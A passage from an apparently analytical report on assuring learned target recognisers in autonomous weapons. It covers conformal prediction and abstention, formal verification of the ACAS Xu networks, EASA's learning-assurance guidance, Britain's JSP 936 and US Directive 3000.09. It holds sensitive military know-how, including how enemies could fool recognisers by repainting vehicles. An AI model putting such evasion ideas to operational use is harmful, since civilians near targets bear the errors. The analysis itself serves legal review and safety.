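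Even where the assumption holds, the 99% is an average over all vehicles. Suppose a weapon fires only when the prediction set is {launcher}, and five of the next 1,000 vehicles are launchers. The guarantee allows about ten of the 1,000 sets to omit the correct label. If all ten are {launcher} sets for civilian vehicles, and the weapon also fires on the five real launchers, ten of its 15 strikes hit civilian vehicles. A reviewer should ask for a separate guarantee for civilian vehicles, which engineers can calculate using calibration data from those vehicles alone.

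Engineers can use the same ranking method to set the threshold of an out-of-distribution detector. This limits how often the detector flags familiar inputs by mistake, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, which is the error rate that people near the target would care about.

### A weapon that holds its fire

These methods matter to the law if the weapon abstains, that is, does not fire when an input looks unfamiliar or the set contains more than one label. Article 52(3) of the Protocol provides a legal basis for abstaining. When it is doubtful whether an object normally used by civilians, such as a school, is serving a military purpose, attackers must presume that it is not. Patriot did nearly the reverse with its identification system, since the lack of a reply was one of the signs that made a track look hostile.

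In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 civilian vehicles are of an unfamiliar type. A recogniser mistakes one in 1,000 of the familiar vehicles for launchers, and 15 of the 50 unfamiliar ones, so it makes about 16 mistakes. A detector that stops it from firing at 80% of the unfamiliar vehicles would reduce this to about four, if it caught the vehicles that would be mistaken for launchers as often as the others. It may catch them less often, because many detectors use the recogniser's own confidence and are most likely to miss the vehicles that most resemble launchers. If all ten unfamiliar vehicles that the detector missed were mistaken for launchers, the total would be about 11.

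Abstention can therefore turn some failures that nobody imagined into a known kind of failure. Nobody has to predict zebra stripes if the detector reacts to them, and testers can estimate how often it misses by showing it objects that the developers have never seen. The estimate is limited by the objects the testers can think of, but it gives the commander a miss rate that was not available before.

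The consequences of abstaining depend on the weapon. A loitering munition that abstains can fly on and disable itself when its time runs out. An air-defence battery that holds fire against a real ballistic missile may leave the people it is defending to be killed. Passing the decision to a human helps if that person has time and better information. In an example by Wood and Rebera, the operator sees on video that a supposed attacker is unarmed. Hawley is doubtful about operators who must wait for such moments, a job that a general described to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

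The 2003 standby order was a form of abstention, and it failed because an officer did not know, or forgot, what "ready" would do. At Minab, the warnings reportedly appeared and people went ahead anyway. A legal review of a weapon that abstains should therefore cover who receives the warning, what they can check in the time available, who may override it and who may change the threshold. An enemy who learns that striped paint makes the weapon hold its fire will paint stripes on whatever it wants to protect. The army using the weapon will then be tempted to make the detector less sensitive.

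## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and what formal verification proves

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only on average, and only for inputs like those used to calibrate it. Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee by proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated property for every input in a defined set, including untested ones. Some of the most studied networks in this field come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones when to turn to avoid other aircraft. They are not weapons. Researchers have proved many properties of these networks, but have also found that a drone following their advice can still nearly collide with another aircraft.

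### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu first calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored the results in a table. Each entry depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to it, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The entry contains a score for each of five options. The drone can stay on course ("clear of conflict"), or turn left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The system advises the option with the lowest score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong choice could be fatal, since it could steer an aircraft towards the intruder.

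The table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for the certified computers that aircraft carry. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce its scores in less than three megabytes. They trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the vertical time. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has about 13,000 weights. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. But simulations test only some of the possible inputs, and a network could give bad advice on the others.

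### Ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a program that could search all of those gaps, and used it to check ten properties of the networks. One property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, "clear of conflict" never has the best score. In symbols, ρ is the distance in feet, θ the direction to the intruder and ψ its heading relative to the drone's, both in radians, and v the speeds in feet per second. The property is that whenever

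1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then s(clear of conflict) > min(s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)).

Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it. The proof covers every combination of values in those ranges, which no number of simulations could do.

The result is also narrower than its description in words suggests, because a network could satisfy the property and still let the aircraft collide. At these speeds the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. In that time even the fastest turn changes the drone's heading by less than three degrees. The property also allows a turn in either direction.

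Across all ten properties, Reluplex ran 171 checks, each testing one property on one network. It proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. The completed checks took about ten days of computing. All but one of the counterexamples concerned a rule that staying on course should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues judged the networks' behaviour acceptable and the rule wrong in these cases, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement with the original table, which they planned to correct by retraining the network.

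### A proof on a toy network

The ACAS Xu networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by its weights, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A toy network with two units is enough to show how a proof works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

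Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Testing random inputs will never produce a counterexample, but it cannot prove the property either, because there are infinitely many inputs.

The quickest method tracks the range of each quantity through the network. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The method treats the two units as independent, although the first reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0 and the second only when x₂ is 1.

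An exact proof splits the problem according to whether each unit is on (its sum is positive) or off:

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Off | On | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

Within each case the ReLUs are linear, so only simple algebra is left. The four cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1. If the engineer had asked for a proof that y never exceeds 0.9, the same calculation would have produced a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

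### Too many cases

Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 units, has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete by encoding standard logic puzzles as networks. No known method solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Reluplex avoids most of the splitting. It first lets units break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it repeatedly. It often needed to split only about a tenth of the units. The most demanding property took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum.

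The best current verifiers combine splitting with better bounds. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. If the verifier substitutes that straight line for both units of the toy network, x₂ cancels out and the bound becomes y ≤ x₁ + ½, which is at most 1.5. That improves on 2 but does not prove a limit of 1, so the verifier splits the first unit. With that unit off, the bound is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 1, which proves the limit for this half of the problem. Only the other half needs a second split, so the proof takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, a good bound early in the search can eliminate a huge number of cases at once. Graphics processors help by calculating many bounds in parallel.

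### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers on computers of equal cost. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including the five that Reluplex had failed to settle, within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

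The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Its results on some of the networks were:

| Networks | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photograph classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
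| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its functions and the questions chosen, as well as its size. The transformers, a newer type of network with more complicated functions than ReLU, were the smallest image networks in the table but had the most questions left open. Their proposers had also removed the easy questions, whereas some of the VGG-16 questions allowed a change to only one pixel.

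Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which made one error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its developers had the AI tool Claude Code write it in two months. Under the rules, a false proof loses points only if another verifier finds a counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, and nobody could show whether the extra ones were right. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to produce its proof. Until then, a weapons reviewer should at least ask for the same result from two independent verifiers.

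Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real chips round numbers. Lockheed's dogfighting agent gave slightly different outputs on two kinds of processor, and the same effect could make a network violate a proved property when an input is very close to the limit. Engineers can deal with this by proving the property with a safety margin.

### The whole flight

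Each of the ten properties concerns a single calculation by one network. But a collision develops over many seconds, with a new calculation each second as both aircraft move and the advice changes. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the network together with the motion of the aircraft.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole loop was safe under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, a drone that followed all advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left.

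They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, second by second, to find the earlier situations that could have led to it. If none of these histories began with the aircraft out of range, more than ten nautical miles apart, the system was safe. To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before running the networks. They then replayed any failure on the original system without rounding.

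The search usually found a real failure in under a minute. In one, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn back into it. In another, the near collision came after 159 seconds. A few seconds earlier, the measured direction to the intruder had jumped from −π to π, which are the same direction, and the advice had switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran suspect the jump caused the failure.

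Not every failure was caused by the networks. In one encounter, the drone turned as soon as the intruder came into range but was too slow to get clear, so a longer range might have prevented the failure. The networks came from an early prototype, so these results do not show that any system in service is unsafe.

Random simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with the two aircraft always at the same altitude, and found about 17 near collisions per batch. When the aircraft were converging vertically, they found only about one near collision in every 14 batches. In the same-altitude simulations, the drone never flew faster than 453 feet per second in a near collision, but the backward search found a near collision at 882 feet per second. A developer who relied on simulation could have concluded that faster drones were safe.

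Researchers obtained a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles an hour), but only for the version of the system that rounds its inputs. The original system failed at 964 feet per second.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a separate proof that a certain range of manoeuvres is always safe, then checks whether the network ever selects one outside that range. The result holds for unlimited time, and the method does not require following the network through the whole flight. Separating the proof from the check seems promising for weapons too, because engineers do not have to repeat the hard reasoning about physics each time they retrain the network.

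### A box and a civilian

Katz and colleagues could state their properties because every input to ACAS Xu is a measured quantity, such as a distance in feet. A weapon's position is also a measured quantity. If its map coordinates are (a, b) and r is the release signal, "never release outside this box" becomes

a < a_min or a > a_max or b < b_min or b > b_max ⇒ r = 0

This rule is so simple that engineers should enforce it in ordinary code rather than leave it to a network. Limits on time and the number of strikes are equally easy to write down, and so is a rule that the weapon must not fire after it receives an abort command.

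But the formula has the same defect as the ACAS Xu properties, because it covers only one moment. Without air resistance, a bomb released at 200 metres per second from a height of 1,000 metres would fall for about 14 seconds and land nearly three kilometres further on, possibly well outside the box. Engineers need to prove a property about the point of impact, so they have to include the physics of the fall, with allowances for wind and navigation errors.

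The rule "never engage a civilian" cannot be written this way, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers and nobody has a formula that picks out the lists that show civilians. Engineers train recognisers because they lack such a formula. The original table at least recorded the right answers for the ACAS Xu networks, but no equivalent exists for pictures of people.

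A perfect description of what civilians look like would not solve the problem either. The correct label can change while the picture stays the same, as may have happened at Minab, and no property of the pixels would then show which label is correct.

Researchers can partly work around the missing formula by using a network to generate the images. In one of the competition's tests, a network takes five numbers and generates an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to prove that the estimate is close for every image generated from a small range of those numbers. The winner proved this in eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Engineers could try the same with a network that generates images of civilians and soldiers. The proof would cover only the images that this network can generate, and somebody would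 still have to show that these include images of real people in a real street.

### Small changes to an image

Most verification of image networks concerns a more modest property called local robustness. A network is locally robust around an image x if no small change alters its answer:

every pixel value of x′ is within δ of its value in x ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

This property is defined precisely in terms of pixels, and it has some value for weapons because an enemy may try to fool a recogniser with slight, carefully calculated changes to an image. A proof shows that no change up to the stated size can fool the recogniser.

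The provable changes are small, however, and training a network to withstand larger ones lowers its accuracy. One network in Ladner and colleagues' report classified 83.5% of the small photographs in a standard collection correctly. For 66.0% of them, the verifier could also prove that the answer would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to two steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The same design, trained to withstand changes of eight steps, classified only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5%. Zebra stripes on a lorry change many pixels by far more than eight steps, so these proofs would not cover them.

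Another test in the competition used realistic camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes. The winner settled 99 of 100 questions, 93 of them with proofs, but the movements were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The Air Force's missile recogniser failed after a much larger change, from an oblique view to an almost overhead one.

A robust network can also be wrong. If a recogniser labels a school bus as a missile launcher, a proof of robustness around that image guarantees that it will still do so when the light changes slightly. A network that identifies radar targets by the surrounding grass could also be proved robust, because small changes to the image leave the grass recognisable. Each proof covers only small variations of one image that engineers already have, and the weapon will encounter new images in use.

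### Proofs about limits

Verification may help show that a weapon meets some legal requirements, even if it can't show that the weapon distinguishes civilians from combatants, which is the most important one. The law also requires attackers to limit a weapon's effects, and those limits are often measurable, like the search box and time limit of the loitering munition described earlier.

A proof could show that the munition's software respects those limits for every possible output of the recogniser. A reviewer would then not need to understand or trust the recogniser. For a weapon meant for an evacuated valley or the open sea, such a proof could be the most useful evidence in the legal review. Certification would also require testing the hardware, because the proof relies on the hardware working correctly.

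The reply is much weaker for a town, where the commander still depends on the recogniser's error rate. The words "formally verified" on a data sheet may also impress people who never read which property the engineers verified. The review should therefore state the property in full, in words a commander can understand, along with the assumptions behind it.

A failed proof also has legal value, because a counterexample gives the exact speeds, distances and angles at which the system goes wrong. Bak and Tran published one in 2022, so anyone who put these networks on a drone now would be using a system with a known failure in known conditions. The range in which a proof succeeds can also be written into the operating conditions. For the rounded-input version of these networks, the drone would have to fly at about 680 miles an hour or faster at all times.

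## Europe's aviation guidance for machine learning as a model for weapons

A proof like those for the ACAS Xu networks needs a formula for the property being proved, and nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a missile launcher". Aviation regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer wants to connect a camera and a neural network to a cockpit display. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by requiring developers to show which conditions they built the model for, where its data came from, how they tested it and how they will monitor it in service. EASA has no authority over weapons, because the regulation it works under excludes military aircraft, but its guidance is among the most detailed attempts by a safety regulator to define what counts as enough evidence for a learned system.

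### Why tracing the code does not work

Approval of ordinary aircraft software depends on traceability. For example, a requirement might be that a warning must sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers break this into smaller requirements, write code for each and test it. They must be able to trace every requirement to code and every line of code to a requirement, so that a reviewer can find missing functions and code that no requirement calls for. They also measure how much of the code their tests run, and treat any line that no test reaches as suspect.

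A neural network can pass the last of these checks, test coverage, without working well. Its code multiplies and adds numbers and applies a simple function such as ReLU, so a single image runs practically all of it and brings coverage close to 100%. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and no requirement explains why a particular weight has the value it does. SAE International, an engineering society, reviewed existing standards in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* to explain why they "cannot be reliably used" for AI.

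EASA's replacement is learning assurance, a set of planned, documented steps meant to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements, perform well enough on new data and tolerate disturbances. Traditional methods still apply to everything around the model, which in a munition would include the fuze, the clock and the code that shrinks each image before the network processes it.

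### Which systems the guidance covers

EASA's main text is the second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024. It sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. This report adds the weapons in the right-hand column for comparison.

| EASA level | Who decides and acts | Comparable weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person, with the system's help | A recogniser that marks possible launchers on a pilot's screen |
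| 2 | The person or the system, while the person has full oversight and can override it | An air-defence gun that fires by itself while an operator can stop each shot |
| 3A | The system, while a person monitors it remotely | A loitering munition with a video link and an abort command |
| 3B | The system alone | The same munition without the link |

The 2024 issue covers only Levels 1 and 2. It deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples, sets a few objectives for models that find patterns in unlabelled data, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA will not accept a model that keeps learning in service.

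A further exclusion, covering software whose failure would be most serious, matters more for weapons. Aviation grades software by the worst consequence of its failure, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). EASA wrote that it would initially refuse learned components at grades A and B, because ways of meeting some of the hardest objectives at those grades did not yet exist. Developers also may not lower the grade of items inside a learned component. A recogniser that chooses a munition's targets would fall under grade A or B, because mistaking a bus for a launcher would kill the passengers. An army that adopted the European scheme as written would have to reject that recogniser, even if its developers had documented it well.

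### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw a system's development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and tests up the right. EASA's diagram is a W, in which engineers train the model and verify it in the left half, then put it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again in the right half.

The system as a whole has one set of operating conditions, and its learned part has another, usually narrower and more detailed, covering such things as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. One limit can depend on another. A target recogniser might be approved for ranges up to two kilometres in full daylight but only 500 metres at dusk. If the munition can fly in snow but nobody has tested the recogniser in snow, something has to keep the munition from attacking in those conditions. EASA therefore wants developers to specify how the system will monitor these limits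 and detect out-of-distribution inputs. Including camera angle in the recogniser's conditions would probably have exposed the weakness of the Air Force missile recogniser before its test.

The list is hard to write. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the learned part. If a general asks for a weapon to use "against armour in open country", someone has to translate "open country" into properties of images, and there is no agreed way to do that.

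Developers must record where each item of data came from, who labelled it and by what rules, and every change made to it since. They split the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set. To check for gaps, they can divide the operating conditions into boxes and count the examples in each. A recogniser with 6 ranges of camera angle, 12 directions from which it may see the vehicle, 5 distances, 4 kinds of light and 6 kinds of ground would have 8,640 boxes. If an army has 400 pictures of an enemy's new launcher, at least 95% of the boxes are empty.

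EASA accepts that counting alone cannot show that a data set is complete, because nobody can list all possible backgrounds in images. A research project it managed concluded that experts must judge completeness case by case. The rule on independence is also weaker than it looks, because it requires only that the test set share no data point with the other two sets. The MSTAR radar images meet that rule even though the training and test pictures share vehicles and ground. A weapons reviewer should also require that the test set use different sites and different individual vehicles.

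Under EASA's guidance, the developer documents the model's design, loss function, starting weights and training curves, and shows that repeating the training gives a similar result. EASA also asks how much the model changes if engineers replace some of the data or start from different random weights. For a recogniser, engineers should compare the retrained versions on swapped backgrounds and new sites as well as on the ordinary test set.

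To verify the model, engineers run it on the test set and on difficult cases such as fog, snow and sensor noise. EASA warns that if the model fails and they revise it, they may need to collect a new test set, because they used the old one to guide their changes. This is a more serious obstacle in war than in aviation. A recogniser that engineers update every three weeks could need fresh, correctly labelled pictures of enemy vehicles each time, just for testing.

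A model trained on large computers rarely fits in a munition unchanged, so engineers may delete some connections or store each weight with fewer digits. The W-shaped process in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) includes a separate verification of the converted model, followed by an independent check of the data and learning. For an image recogniser, engineers should run the test pictures on the munition's processor and compare the original and converted models' answers on each picture, because the total score would stay the same if the conversion corrected ten mistakes about lorries and introduced ten about ambulances.

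The system records data in service so that the developer can keep checking its safety, investigators can reconstruct accidents, and somebody can notice when conditions drift away from the training data. An airliner returns with its recordings, but a loitering munition destroys its recorder when it detonates, so only the data it transmitted survives, and jamming may prevent even that. The correct label is often missing too, because nobody can inspect a wreck behind enemy lines to confirm what the target was. If troops later recapture some ground and inspect 10 of 40 strikes, those ten come only from places where the army advanced, which may be quite different from the rest.

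### A worked example: spotting other aircraft

Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, wrote two reports with EASA. The second applies the W-shaped process to the company's visual traffic detection system, which looks for other aircraft in camera images. Daedalean's chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, told Avionics International in *Second EASA Joint Report Explains Key Elements* (2021) that the regulator would make the final decision, but that the company had "at least enough to file a real application for a real system".

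One piece of evidence is particularly hard to supply for such a detector. EASA asks for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than it did in development. If E_in is the error rate in development and E_out the expected error rate in use, the developer has to show that

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the gap the developer can tolerate and δ the accepted chance that the statement is wrong. The classical theory gives a gap of at most

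√[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

for N training examples and a model family of VC dimension d, the measure of flexibility that also appeared in the limit for new domains. With a million images, a VC dimension of one million and δ = 1%, the permitted gap is 83 percentage points. A detector that was wrong on 2% of its training images could be wrong on 85% of new ones without contradicting the theory. EASA concedes, drawing on its first report with Daedalean, that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

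Its alternative is to calculate the bound from a large test set, so that the bound does not depend on the model's flexibility. For n independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits the excess error to √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 10,000 images and δ = 1%, the limit is 1.5 percentage points, which looks usable.

The bound is usable only if the images are independent. A camera that films an approaching aircraft for 20 seconds at 10 frames a second produces 200 nearly identical pictures. Ten thousand frames may therefore come from only 50 encounters, and a bound calculated from encounters instead of frames grows to 21 percentage points. Independence also matters for safety. A detector that misses a tenth of all frames at random will almost certainly spot every aircraft within a second. One that misses every frame of one encounter in ten, because white gliders disappear against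 cloud, has the same error rate per frame but is far more dangerous.

For a target recogniser, the dangerous error is a false alarm, and developers might try to reduce false alarms by requiring five consecutive matching frames before the weapon attacks. This would cut a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame to about one in ten billion if the errors were independent, but a tractor that resembles a launcher in one frame will probably resemble it in the next four. The developer should therefore report errors per vehicle and base the bound on the error rate on the number of vehicles and places in the test set, which may be a dozen for a rare enemy launcher.

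All these bounds also assume that the new images come from the same source as the old ones. For air traffic, this is roughly true over a few years, because airlines do not repaint their aircraft to deceive detectors.

### The rules in December 2026

The concept paper is guidance, and the binding rules are still unfinished. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. It sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. The AI Act exempts military systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the consultation had closed in March and that EASA had not yet answered the comments. A second proposal is meant to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s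 first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, but had not published it when Ryan wrote.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, AI based on written rules and logic, and Level 3 systems, including operations with no human user present, so it is the first version to cover the kinds of machine that most worry people about autonomous weapons. EASA describes the draft as exploratory, and the formal proposal of 2025 has a narrower scope.

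Industry is writing a companion standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which would give manufacturers an agreed way to develop and certify aircraft and ground equipment that contain machine learning. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International set up the joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the standard the first international one of its kind. In August 2025 the two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so guidance suited to a dogfighting system trained that way will take longer.

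### What an army could copy

An army can adopt the record-keeping without waiting for any of these documents. A file recording the source, date, camera angle, place and labelling history of every training image would let a legal reviewer find many of the weaknesses described in earlier sections without understanding the network. EASA's list of common errors includes taking data from a single source and using one camera in development and a different one in service.

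Stated operating conditions also carry over well to weapons, because a reviewer can assess a weapon under those conditions and a commander can check whether they hold. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants, "What should the system not be used for?" Every weapon's file should answer that question on its first page, in terms a commander can check from the ground.

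EASA's guidance on change control is just as practical. It calls for strict records of model versions, so that only tested and approved ones enter service. If records identify the exact model weights each munition carried, investigators can feed the last transmitted picture to the same model after a mistaken strike and see whether it repeats the error. A reviewer can also set rules for updates in advance, such as requiring a short fixed test for a model retrained on new paint schemes and a full review for one that gains a new type of target.

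The same conference paper includes a principle for software tools that would suit target-list software. A tool may not need formal approval if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without such a check. An analyst who looks at a suggested target for 20 seconds, using the same picture and the same old database as the software, has done little to verify it independently. EASA's related point about supervision is that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

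### Where weapons differ

Civil regulators can assume that fog and other natural hazards won't change to exploit a camera's weaknesses, but an enemy who learns a munition's operating conditions will try to fight outside them. EASA requires a security assessment, including protection against tampering with the training data. That helps against sabotage during development but not against an enemy who repaints a lorry to fool the munition. Publishing the operating conditions is good practice for an airliner, but for a munition it would show the enemy how to disguise its vehicles.

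Data is scarcer for weapons developers than for aviation companies. A company that needs more pictures of runways can hire an aeroplane and fly more approaches, but developers who need pictures of a foreign launcher depend on intelligence pictures, captured examples and computer-generated images. EASA allows artificial data but prefers real data for the test set, with artificial examples to fill in rare conditions. It makes an exception for networks that imitate an accurate physical model, because that model can supply the right answers. No such model exists for how an enemy vehicle will look in the future, so a test set of generated launchers partly measures how well the recogniser performs on the generator's images rather than on real launchers.

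Secrecy also weakens the process by limiting who can check the data. Outside specialists found the problems with MSTAR because its images were public, and they kept finding new ones for two decades. A classified dataset may have the same flaws and only a handful of people cleared to look for them. A state can reduce this problem by giving a separate team access to the data or by exchanging reviewers with an ally, though allies may be reluctant to show each other their best images.

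EASA is also separate from the companies that apply to it, and can refuse their applications. In a legal review of a weapon, the same ministry usually buys the weapon, tests it and approves it. An internal regulator can still have the power to enforce rules. Britain created its Military Aviation Authority inside the defence ministry in 2010, after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft and its 14 crew over Afghanistan. The authority regulates military airworthiness, but no comparable body in Britain certifies that a recogniser can tell a launcher from a crane lorry.

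The last difference, which would remain even with perfect data and a strict regulator, is that a target recogniser can meet its requirements and still contribute to an unlawful attack. Aviation safety analysis starts from the ways a function can fail, and the right answer for a traffic detector does not depend on context. But a vehicle correctly identified as a launcher may have a crew that is surrendering or a clinic next door. Under learning assurance, that would still count as a correct detection. Some of these cases can become requirements, such as a ban on strikes within 200 metres of a listed hospital. The rest depend on the commander's judgement about the particular attack, which evidence about the model cannot replace.

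### Britain's directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is the ministry's main policy on the safe and responsible use of AI. According to AGORA's summary, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, the directive requires the ministry to comply with national and international law whenever it develops or uses AI, and to follow five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. It also covers safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life.

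It begins with the law, whereas EASA's guidance has no reason to start from the law of war. According to AI Knowledge Tree's *Principles into Practice*, a discussion aid made with the ministry's science laboratory, it also requires people who work with AI systems to have suitable qualifications and experience, so that they understand the systems' behaviour and limits. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to react fast and trust the computer, so if units applied such a rule, it could prevent deaths that better data would not.

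The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, so outsiders can judge only part of the scheme. UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to check that its AI complies with the ethical principles, which means these officers work for the organisations they check. The directive has also proved difficult to put into practice, and *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) is devoted to the practical challenges of using it for assurance.

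The British and European texts would work better together than alone. A reviewer could use JSP 936 to decide who is responsible and which law applies, and EASA's objectives to decide which files to ask for. A principle of "reliability" becomes much easier to enforce once somebody has to list which of those files are missing.

### The missing pathway for learned pilots

Colonel Valpiani spoke about certification when officials announced the X-62A dogfights in 2024. Breaking Defense paraphrased him as saying that no pathway to flight certification exists, and quoted him directly as describing how to use machine learning in aviation, how to do so safely and how to train the systems as "fundamental questions". He was speaking about permission to fly. He did not say that such an aircraft could never be safe or that its use in war would be unlawful, and he expected the technology to support human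 pilots without necessarily replacing them.

EASA's guidance of the same year would not have provided the pathway. It left out reinforcement learning, the method used to train the dogfighting agents. Losing control of a jet can be catastrophic, so the agent would also fall into a grade that EASA refused to consider. The X-62A arguably fits Level 2 because a safety pilot aboard can take over, but the combat drones meant to follow it carry no pilot and would often be at Level 3. The 2026 draft takes up reinforcement learning and Level 3, at least as subjects for discussion. American civil research has run into the same difficulty. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ended in 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify learned flight control and collision avoidance with confidence.

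A flight certificate will be useful once one exists. Much of what it must establish can be measured, such as whether the aircraft keeps its distance from others and stays within the limits of its airframe. Trusted software can enforce some of those limits whatever the agent does. Such a certificate could cover most of the learned behaviour of a drone that flies itself to a target chosen by a person. If the drone also chose the target, that choice would need separate evidence, and civil regulators have no reason to work out what that evidence should be.

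## The US directive on autonomous weapons and how much testing can show

Civil regulators have no reason to decide what evidence should support a learned system's choice of target, so defence ministries have to. The best-known rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as expected, but it does not define "sufficient". Statistics can show how much confidence a given number of tests provides, which for rare failures is less than most people would guess.

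### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that the people in charge of a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force, but it does not define that phrase. It does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each strike.

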